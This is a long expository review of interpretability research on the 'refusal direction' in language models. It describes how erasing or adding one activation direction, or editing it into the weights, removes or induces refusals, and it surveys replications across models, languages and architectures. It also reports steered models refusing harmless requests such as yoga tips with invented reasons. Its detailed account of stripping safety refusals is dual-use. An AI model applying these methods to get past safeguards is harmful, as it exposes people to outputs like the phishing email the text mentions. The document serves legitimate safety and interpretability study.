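Let $r$ be the chosen direction, scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x).$$

Multiplying $r$ by the dot product $r \cdot x$ gives the part of $x$ along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part.

Take an invented model whose activations have three entries, with $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A harmful prompt produces $x = (5, 0, 2)$. Then

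$$r \cdot x = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0 \times 2 = 3,$$

$$x' = (5, 0, 2) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, -2.4, 2).$$

The new activation's component along $r$ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The third entry and everything else at right angles to $r$ stay the same.

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every token and in every layer, both after the attention block and after the MLP. If they erased it only once, a later layer could write it back into the residual stream. Ablating in every layer may be unnecessary, though. In Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the thirteen models, they found that ablation in layers 14 to 17 alone worked about as well as ablation in all layers. Starting the ablation after layer 17 had little effect, which suggests that the model uses the direction in a narrow band of layers and that its refusal is mostly determined by the end of that band.

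For addition, they use the difference-in-means at its original length, which is the distance between the two averages. In the invented model, suppose this vector is 3 units long, so that it equals (1.8, 2.4, 0). A harmless prompt produces $y = (4, -3, 1)$, which extends 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 units along the direction. Adding the vector gives

$$y' = (4, -3, 1) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (5.8, -0.6, 1),$$

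which extends 3 units, as far as the harmful prompt did. Addition takes place only in the layer from which the direction came, but at every token, including those that the model goes on to write. It is a forceful intervention, and Arditi and colleagues think that a gentler one would often be enough.

Erasing a direction can work better than subtracting a vector. In the same example, ablation leaves the harmless activation $y$ unchanged because $y$ has no component along the direction. Subtracting (1.8, 2.4, 0) would instead turn $y$ into (2.2, −5.4, 1), whose component along the direction is −3, a value that may never have occurred in training. In real models, too, the component along the refusal direction was close to zero for most harmless prompts, while it was strongly positive for harmful ones. When Arditi and colleagues tried plain subtraction in particular layers, they could not consistently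 stop refusals while keeping the text coherent.

Ablation loses this advantage when harmless prompts do not sit near zero along the direction. If they averaged 10 units and harmful prompts averaged 13, setting everything to zero would push both groups far from their usual range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that ablation made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, write nonsense. Ablation removes the information that a linear formula could read from the direction, but the rest of the network may not be able to use the resulting activation.

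### A hundred harmful requests

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of misuse, including malware, fraud, disinformation and physical harm. Each model responded to each instruction twice, once as released and once with its refusal direction erased.

Arditi and colleagues gave every answer two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the answer contains any phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that reads the request and the answer, then labels the answer safe or unsafe. The released models refused nearly all of the requests. After ablation, refusals fell sharply in all thirteen models, and Llama Guard 2 labelled most of the answers unsafe. Gemma 7B, for instance, wrote a phishing email when asked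 for one.

Phrase matching misses refusals that use words not on its list, and it counts a response as a refusal if the model apologises and then complies. It also cannot tell a helpful answer from gibberish, since neither contains an apology. Llama Guard was meant to solve that problem, but *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that it often labels nonsense as unsafe. In the paper's examples, the experimenters had intervened on a Llama model so strongly that its text became incoherent, and both phrase matching and Llama Guard counted the outputs as successful jailbreaks.

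If ablation had broken a model, it might therefore have looked as if the model had stopped refusing. The JailbreakBench scores alone don't rule this out. Stronger evidence comes from a second benchmark with a stricter judge, and from tests of whether the ablated models can still do ordinary tasks.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) erased random directions to test whether erasing any direction at all would disturb a model enough to stop it refusing. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, erasing as many as ten random directions did not change the refusal rate. In Qwen 3 1.7B, the smallest model, erasing random directions raised the share of harmful requests that it answered from 22 to 45 per cent. Erasing that model's difference-in-means direction raised the share to 80 per cent, so the choice of direction still mattered.

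Erasing a random direction has little effect because, in a space with 4,096 dimensions, such a direction typically captures about 1/64 of an activation's length. The refusal direction is unusual because harmful prompts produce activations with a large component along it, and the later layers respond to that component. Smaller models have fewer dimensions, so erasing a random direction removes a larger share of the activation, which may partly explain why Qwen 3 1.7B was less stable.

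### A hundred harmless requests

The reverse test used 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The unmodified models rarely refused them, but adding the direction made the models refuse most. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. When asked for five books about machine learning, it replied that providing such a list "would be unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification can be addictive and should not be used in teaching.

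The model adapts these refusals to the topic and produces made-up reasons for them, so the added vector seems to trigger the whole behaviour of refusing, not just a stock apology. It's hard to tell from the replies whether the model now treats yoga as dangerous or was only pushed into refusing and then produced a reason to fit.

The 2024 work both induced and removed refusals, and inducing them was less novel. Zou and colleagues had already added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They had also published an example, on one prompt and one model, of removing a refusal by reversing the direction. The new contribution in 2024 was a method that removed refusals across a hundred requests and thirteen models while keeping the text coherent.

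### Llama 2 and its system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also compared their method with other jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. For this comparison they wrote the ablation into the model's weights, which has the same effect as removing the direction from its activations as it runs. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for deciding whether an answer does what the request asked. The study of sparse autoencoders found this classifier more accurate than phrase matching or Llama Guard, because it is instructed to discount irrelevant and harmless output.

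The table gives the percentage of requests for which the edited model produced the harmful content, with and without the model's default system prompt.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In Qwen, the method worked about as well as attacks that search for a separate jailbreak for each request, and the system prompt made little difference. In Llama 2, the system prompt blocked most of the effect. With that prompt, the edited 70-billion-parameter model produced harmful content for only 7 of the 159 requests.

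Llama 2's default system prompt is a paragraph of instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's is little more than a statement that it is a helpful assistant. One plausible explanation is that ablation removes the tendency to refuse that a model acquired in training but leaves its ability to follow written instructions, including an instruction not to give harmful answers. Llama 2 may also follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does. The figures in the table cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models differ in both their prompts and their training.

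Erasing the direction does not generally prevent refusal in Llama 2 with its system prompt, so the model must have some other way to refuse. This exception matters for the scientific claim, but it matters little for security because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt.

Even without a system prompt, a fifth or more of the requests in most rows failed. Some of these failures may not be refusals, because a model, particularly one with 7 billion parameters, can try to comply but give an answer too vague or incompetent for the classifier to count. The HarmBench scores therefore probably understate how thoroughly ablation suppresses refusal, and the earlier two scores may overstate how often it yields a useful answer.

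### Side effects

A method that stopped refusals by damaging a model's general abilities would reveal little about refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran the edited models on standard tests, including MMLU for general knowledge, ARC for school science and GSM8K for mathematical word problems. For most of the thirteen models, the changes were within the margin of error. In the largest model of each family, no score on these three tests changed by more than 1.5 points, and some rose.

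*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives a similar result for newer models, with a random direction for comparison. It used 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Model | Unmodified score (%) | Change with refusal direction erased (points) | Change with random direction erased (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
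| Qwen 3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Only the 2.1-point drop in Qwen 3 32B suggests any damage, and one such drop among six models is weak evidence.

TruthfulQA is the exception: in the 2024 study, accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of every family. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss. A model that refuses less may also be more likely to accept a false premise.

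Wollschläger and colleagues found the same drop in all seven models they tested, and it was often larger. They also trained a direction by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps to improve a numerical objective. The objective favoured directions that controlled refusal and penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference-in-means erased | Trained direction erased |
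|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The trained direction removed refusals about as well as the difference-in-means direction, and on average it avoided 40 per cent of the loss on TruthfulQA. So a good part of that loss came from other things the difference-in-means direction captures besides refusal. The trained direction still lowered the score in every model, so refusing and resisting false claims may have something in common.

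The side effects may not stay mild on harder tasks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Erasing the refusal direction generally lowered their scores on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). One possible reason is that these tests require many correct steps in a row, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error. Another is that the direction came from activations in the chain of thought, whereas the original method used activations at the end of the prompt. The two kinds of direction had little in common in these models, so the original method might not lower scores as much.

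Benchmarks also miss some kinds of damage to a model. A model can keep its MMLU score and still become less coherent in long conversations. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures coherence, so they used several.

### Why they call it an existence proof

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. It shows that each of the thirteen models has a direction with these effects, but they do not claim to have found the best direction or the best way to extract one. They admit their selection procedure relies on rules of thumb.

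This modest claim is easier to defend because one example is enough to show that something exists, however it was found. A clumsy procedure may miss a direction that exists or find one with needless side effects, but it cannot make a useless direction suppress refusal on a hundred new prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues obtained a better direction by training, which improves the method without contradicting the original claim. They also found that several different directions can control refusal in the same model, which challenges the word "single" in the original paper's title.

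Arditi and colleagues also warn that the claim may not hold for models they did not test, particularly larger ones and the proprietary models of the time, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. The claim does not explain how a model gets from the words of a request to the refusal direction, or from the direction to the words of a refusal. The paper begins to address one part of this by analyzing how certain nonsense suffixes that jailbreak a model suppress the direction.

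### What the direction stands for

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of erasing or adding the direction. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what it represents in the model. It could represent harm, danger, or something with no English name. Their data could not have settled the question because the models refused the harmful prompts, so the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

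Zou and colleagues had already seen a sign that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. They could still use harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B to identify harmful requests that ended in a jailbreak suffix, even though the suffix made the model much less likely to refuse.

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires prompts where one occurs without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last marker token before the reply.

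At each place they computed the average activation for two ordinary groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then asked which average an unusual prompt's activation $h$ resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

A positive score means the prompt is grouped with the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, harmful prompts that the model accepted mostly scored positive and harmless prompts that it refused mostly scored negative, so the activations there sorted prompts by harmfulness. At the last marker token, the pattern reversed, and the activations sorted prompts by whether the model would refuse them.

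When Zhao and colleagues left out the marker tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96 to 58.9 per cent in Llama 3, from 98 to 81.3 per cent in Qwen 2 and from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama 2. Part of the decision to refuse seems to form only at these tokens, where researchers usually extract the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues used steering as a causal test. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding either one could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. They therefore appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer yes if it now treated the request as harmful, and no if it had only been pushed towards refusing. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to produce an affirmative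 answer such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still produced "No".

In these three models, the direction at the last marker token is closer to a readiness to refuse than to a judgement that the request is harmful. If the same is true of Gemma 7B, the model probably refused to discuss yoga without representing the topic as harmful. But the evidence comes from other, similarly small models, and the answer may depend on which token a direction is taken from. Arditi and colleagues found that the last token worked well for most of their models but that earlier marker tokens worked better for some, so the thirteen directions called "the refusal direction" may not all represent the same thing.

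## Replications in other models and languages

Other researchers can check the effect reported in the 2024 refusal study by Arditi and colleagues in the original thirteen models, look for it in models the study didn't test, or test the explanation that a model refuses by means of one internal direction. People have found the effect again in most of the models they tried, including some from 2025 and 2026 with quite different designs. The explanation has needed more revision. Reproducing the effect supports it only weakly, because a direction that researchers can use to control refusal need not be the variable that the model itself uses.

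### Small independent reproductions

The experiment takes little enough computing that one person can repeat it at home. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, a comparison on a personal website, covers seven models, including two from the original study. It erased one direction at a time and used another language model to judge how far the answers complied with harmful requests. The table gives the result for the best direction in each model.

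| Model | In the 2024 study | Compliance after erasing one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | Yes | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | 90 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | No | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 80 |
| Phi-3 Mini | No | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 15 |

The effect replicated in both of the original models and in two new ones, but not in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini or the two Llama 3.2 models. The author thinks that the Llama 3.2 models spread refusal over several directions. However, the failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because the search may have missed a better direction. It tested one candidate per layer, whereas the original procedure tested several token positions in every layer, and the exact place can matter a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction from layer 9 produced 80 per cent compliance, while those from layers 8 and 10 produced 10 and 34 per cent.

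Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, ran a smaller but more careful test in June on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Leung set the success criteria before running any model. Erasing the direction had to lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 50 percentage points, and by at least 25 points more than erasing a random direction did. Adding the direction had to raise refusals of harmless requests by the same margins.

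The first model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, could not be tested. It refused only about 40 per cent of the harmful requests before any intervention, so the rate could not fall by the required 50 points. The result is therefore not evidence for or against a refusal direction in Gemma 3 1B. The second model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, initially refused every harmful request and met all the criteria.

| Refusal rate (%) | No intervention | Refusal direction | Random direction |
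|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, direction erased | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless requests, direction added | 16 | 84 | 9 |

A second run with newly sampled prompts gave similar results, with refusals of harmful requests falling to 12 per cent. The random control is more informative for addition than for ablation. Leung gave the random vector the same length as the real one when adding it, but ablating a random direction usually has little effect. Leung also relied on phrase matching, which doesn't distinguish useful answers from broken ones.

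Two models trained by the same procedure can have different weaknesses, so the effect might depend on chance in training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment on twelve models that differed only in their random starting points. Erasing the refusal direction taken from one fixed layer and token position made ten of the models at least twice as vulnerable to plainly worded harmful requests, and the other two nearly twice as vulnerable.

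### Transfer between languages

Arditi and colleagues used English prompts. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues machine-translated the prompts into thirteen other languages and tested models on 572 harmful requests in each. They translated the answers back into English and scored them with WildGuard, a classifier that labels each answer as refusal or compliance.

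Without any intervention, the models refused harmful requests far less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of them in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. In all three models for which they give figures, Yoruba was the language that clearly did not qualify.

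They then extracted a refusal direction from the English prompts and erased it while the models answered requests in the other languages. Compliance rose substantially in every safety-aligned language, in models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. In all three models used for that test, erasing any one of these directions brought compliance close to or above 90 per cent in every safety-aligned language. Adding a direction also lowered compliance across languages. The English direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance to zero in most languages, though only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

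These results suggest that the direction does more than make English phrases such as "I cannot" more likely. If that were all it did, removing a direction derived from English prompts would be unlikely to stop a model from refusing in Thai, or vice versa.

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by noting that the refusal directions they extracted from different languages were nearly parallel, so erasing one removed most of the others. The same models refuse less often in some languages, which they attribute to harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together in those languages, so that a harmful prompt produces a weaker signal along the direction. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the groups overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

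The score does not always match refusal rates. It was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, although Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. A more direct test supports the geometric explanation better. The harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the harmless prompts and the refused ones. When the researchers shifted refused prompts towards the answered ones, the models no longer refused 20 to 70 per cent of them. Shifting the answered prompts in the opposite direction made the models refuse nearly all of them.

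### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was also the only language in that study with very little text and software for training and testing models. To find out whether Yoruba was typical, Ivanova repeated the procedure in October 2026 with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen 2.5 14B (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026). Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik.

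Such high starting values make the raw results misleading. If a model already complies with 92 per cent of requests, ablation can add at most 8 points, and a compliance rate of 92 per cent afterwards may mean that ablation did nothing. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the available room each ablation used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

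where $c$ is the share of harmful requests with which the model complied. The English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0 to 99.1 per cent, which is 7.1 of the 8 available points, so $\Delta$ is about 0.9. A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that it refused more often than before.

The table shows compliance in each language after ablation, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

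| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8 (1.0) | 99.8 (1.0) | 97.7 (0.8) | 99.1 (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.9) | 95.5 (0.9) | 89.5 (0.1) | 96.5 (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.0) | 43.9 (0.3) | 72.2 (−1.3) | 84.6 (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.3) | 71.9 (0.6) | 88.6 (0.1) | 92.0 (0.0) |

The English direction worked in every language, and the Belarusian one worked well in all but Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work even in their own languages. However, erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7 to 71.9 per cent in Belarusian and from 4.9 to 33.2 per cent in English. These increases are substantial, though much smaller than those from erasing the English direction, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik.

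The correction also becomes unstable when compliance has little room to rise. One percentage point of compliance changes $\Delta$ by about 0.01 in English but by 0.125 in Tajik. In Bashkir, compliance fell only from 87.9 to 72.2 per cent, yet $\Delta$ is −1.3.

The directions from Bashkir and Tajik probably failed because the model complies with nearly all prompts in these languages, harmful or harmless, so the difference-in-means captures little about refusal. Ivanova describes these directions as weak or noisy, which fits their silhouette scores of 0.05 for Bashkir and 0.07 for Tajik, compared with 0.36 for English and 0.17 for Belarusian. The Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English direction at the layer where the English one was extracted. The two were more alike in later layers, so the model may represent something related to refusal in Bashkir at a different depth.

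Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages. This suggests that the model has a way of refusing that works across languages, but that harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik seldom trigger it. Ivanova replicated the effect of the English direction but found the parallel geometry only in Belarusian.

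Translation quality is a weak point in both studies, especially this one. Ivanova does not speak the three languages studied, so she checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. If a request is garbled in translation, the model may ramble instead of refusing, and the classifier may then count the response as compliance.

### Reasoning models

Because a reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, the decision to refuse can form at any point in that chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests this in four models, and its three authors include Andy Arditi, the first author of the original study. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more closely than answers from different chains, so the chain of thought affected whether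 the model refused. In one DeepSeek model, refusal of some prompts depended on the first sentence of the chain, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing.

The researchers then erased refusal directions from activations either at the end of the prompt or throughout the chain of thought. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The table gives the average scores on 24 prompts that all four unmodified models refused.

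| Model | Direction from end of prompt | Direction from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the chat models of 2024. The scores are rough because there were only 24 prompts and unfinished answers counted as zero.

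In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied the model in the first row more closely, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They subtracted its refusal vector instead of erasing the direction. With this steering, the model complied with 39 per cent of the requests when they kept the chain of thought it had written without steering, 70 per cent when they removed the chain of thought, and 94 per cent when they let it write a new one under steering. The unsteered model complied with 48 per cent when they gave it the chain of thought written under steering.

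The original chain of thought therefore helped the model refuse even after the activations had changed. This is probably because the chain often contains ethical objections, which the model reads again as it writes the answer, although Yang and colleagues did not test which sentences mattered. Refusal in this model thus depends on the text it has already written as well as on a single direction in its activations.

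The 94 per cent figure is about as high as for ordinary chat models, but the end-of-prompt direction scored only 0.29 in the same model in the table above. The two experiments used different interventions, prompts and judges, so it is too early to say that reasoning models in general resist these interventions better. The judge matters particularly here. On 50 answers that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, matching typical refusal phrases identified only 36 per cent of the refusals, whereas a version of Llama Guard labelled 86 per cent of all answers correctly. Applying the phrase matching used in 2024 to this model would therefore count many refusals as successes for ablation.

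### Mixture-of-experts and vision-language models

Every transformer in the 2024 study used the same weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. If refusal depended on which experts the router picked, one fixed vector might not control it.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that subtracting one refusal vector was enough to reduce refusals in three mixture-of-experts models. They used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered in full, before and after steering.

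| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 → 94 | 0 → 66 | 0 → 83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46 → 92 | 8 → 77 | 6 → 77 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 64 → 90 | 35 → 94 | 52 → 93 |

OLMoE is a weak test because it already answered most of the requests when it had no system prompt. GPT-OSS is a much stronger one. The results may also help explain why Llama 2 kept refusing after ablation as long as it had its default system prompt. Marbut and colleagues label their longer prompt "llama-2", but it protected their models much less. This suggests that Llama 2's continued refusals had more to do with how Meta trained it than with the wording of the prompt. The comparison is not exact, since Marbut and colleagues subtracted a vector and the earlier study erased a direction.

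They also tried to trace the effect to single experts. A vector computed from one expert's output recovered 78 per cent of the full effect on average when the search covered every layer, but only 54 per cent in the layer and token position that worked best for the full vector. The experts that the router picked more often for harmful prompts did not reliably give effective vectors. Refusal in these models is therefore hard to attribute to a particular component, even though it is easy to control from the residual stream.

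Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that erasing one direction also removed most refusals from a much larger model, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters, although some refusals survived in a few categories of content. Ablation does not work on every design, however. It broke the recurrent network in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*.

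There is less evidence on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines methods that alter activations to make these models refuse more. The increase in refusals depended on the chosen direction in 13 of 15 conditions, or 11 after correcting for multiple tests. A second judge changed the size of the effect but not this conclusion. The audit shows that directions can influence refusal in these models, but it doesn't repeat the original experiment, in which erasing a direction removed refusal.

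### Choice of prompts and newer releases

Some failures come from the search for a direction rather than from the model. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues found many unusable candidates in Qwen 2.5. The choice of harmless prompts may also matter. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found no working direction in a small Qwen 3.5 model when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic, but found working directions when they did not.

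That finding comes from one model with an unusual design, tested on ten prompts per setting. It probably isn't a general rule, because the person who compared the seven small models also matched harmful and harmless prompts closely and still found directions that worked in Qwen and Gemma. But it does suggest that a failed replication may be due to the choice of prompts.

In November 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from several model families and found that refusal was not uniformly harder or easier to remove from the newer ones. It should have become harder to remove if developers had learned to protect it better.

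### Refusal and the format of the question

Nearly all of these studies test the explanation by changing activations. Another test is to change the wording of a question and measure the activations. If refusal depends on the direction, the activations should have a smaller component along it when the new wording gets the model to answer.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question in an open form and in a multiple-choice form that required a single-letter answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, even when it usually refused the open version of the same question.

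They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and its refusal direction at layer 11. For questions that the model usually refused in open form, the similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A separate set of harmful prompts scored 0.34. These results match what the explanation predicts, but they do not prove that the lower similarity caused the model to answer. They may also help explain why the refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions in 2023 hardly changed free-form answers.

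The same test was inconclusive in Qwen 3 8B. The similarities were in the expected order but all close to zero, and the model refused too few of the open questions for a reliable comparison. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore treat the result as only suggestive.

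## Whether refusal is one direction or several

In the title of their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues attribute refusal to "a single direction". At the least, this means that erasing or adding one direction is enough to control refusal. It could also mean that no other direction would work, that every kind of refusal depends on the same direction, or that the direction represents one clear concept. The 2024 experiments could not settle these stronger claims, because the success of one direction is not evidence about directions that nobody tried.

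Some geometry helps in reading the later results. Suppose that a model decides whether to refuse only by how far an activation extends along one direction $w$, and that a harmful prompt produces an activation $c\,w$. If an experimenter erases a different direction, at an angle $\theta$ to $w$, the amount left along $w$ is

$$c\,(1 - \cos^2\theta).$$

If the ablated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with $w$, three quarters of the signal along $w$ survives, and if the two are at right angles, all of it does. Adding $\alpha$ units along a direction at angle $\theta$ to $w$ moves the activation $\alpha\cos\theta$ units along $w$, so a larger $\alpha$ can make up for a smaller cosine. Ablation has no adjustable strength, so in this simple model many directions can cause refusal when added, but few can stop it when ablated.

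### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions with the training method described earlier. Starting from a random vector $r$, it reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\mathrm{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{abl}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{add}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ret}}.$$

The ablation term is small when erasing $r$ makes the model answer harmful requests. The addition term is small when adding $r$ makes the model refuse harmless requests. The retain term is small when erasing $r$ hardly changes the answers to harmless requests. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

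They then trained whole regions of directions. A concept cone is the set of all vectors

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero, where the edges $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular edges. The coefficients cannot be negative, since a negative one would push against refusal. During training, the researchers applied the loss above to directions sampled from inside the cone as well as to the edges, so that every direction in the cone should control refusal.

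"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models it tested. Each cone was checked by erasing 256 directions sampled from it, one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions were poor at removing refusal, and in Gemma 2 2B the weakest ones became much worse at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more room for perpendicular directions (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest). Inducing refusal was easier than removing it, and most directions could induce it even in the larger cones.

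A cone shows that more than one direction works, but refusal could still depend only on the signal along a single line, $w$, meaning the activation's component in that direction. Suppose $w$ runs through the middle of the cone. Its cosine with each of the $N$ edges is then $1/\sqrt{N}$, so erasing one edge leaves $1 - 1/N$ of the signal, which is half in two dimensions and 80 per cent in five. If refusal required a strong signal, erasing any edge of a small cone might stop it, and erasing an edge would have less effect as the cone gained dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues observed a similar decline. This toy model ignores what later layers do, but it shows that a cone alone is not evidence of several mechanisms.

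Another of their experiments gives better evidence on whether the directions do different things. They sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B, generated an answer with each one erased, and kept the most successful answer to each harmful request. With few samples, this worked better than sampling the same number of answers with one trained direction erased. With many samples, random variation between answers mattered more than the choice of direction. Different directions therefore seem to help with somewhat different prompts, but the advantage is limited.

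### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, erasing $v$ does not change the component along $r$:

$$r \cdot \big(x - v\,(v \cdot x)\big) = r \cdot x.$$

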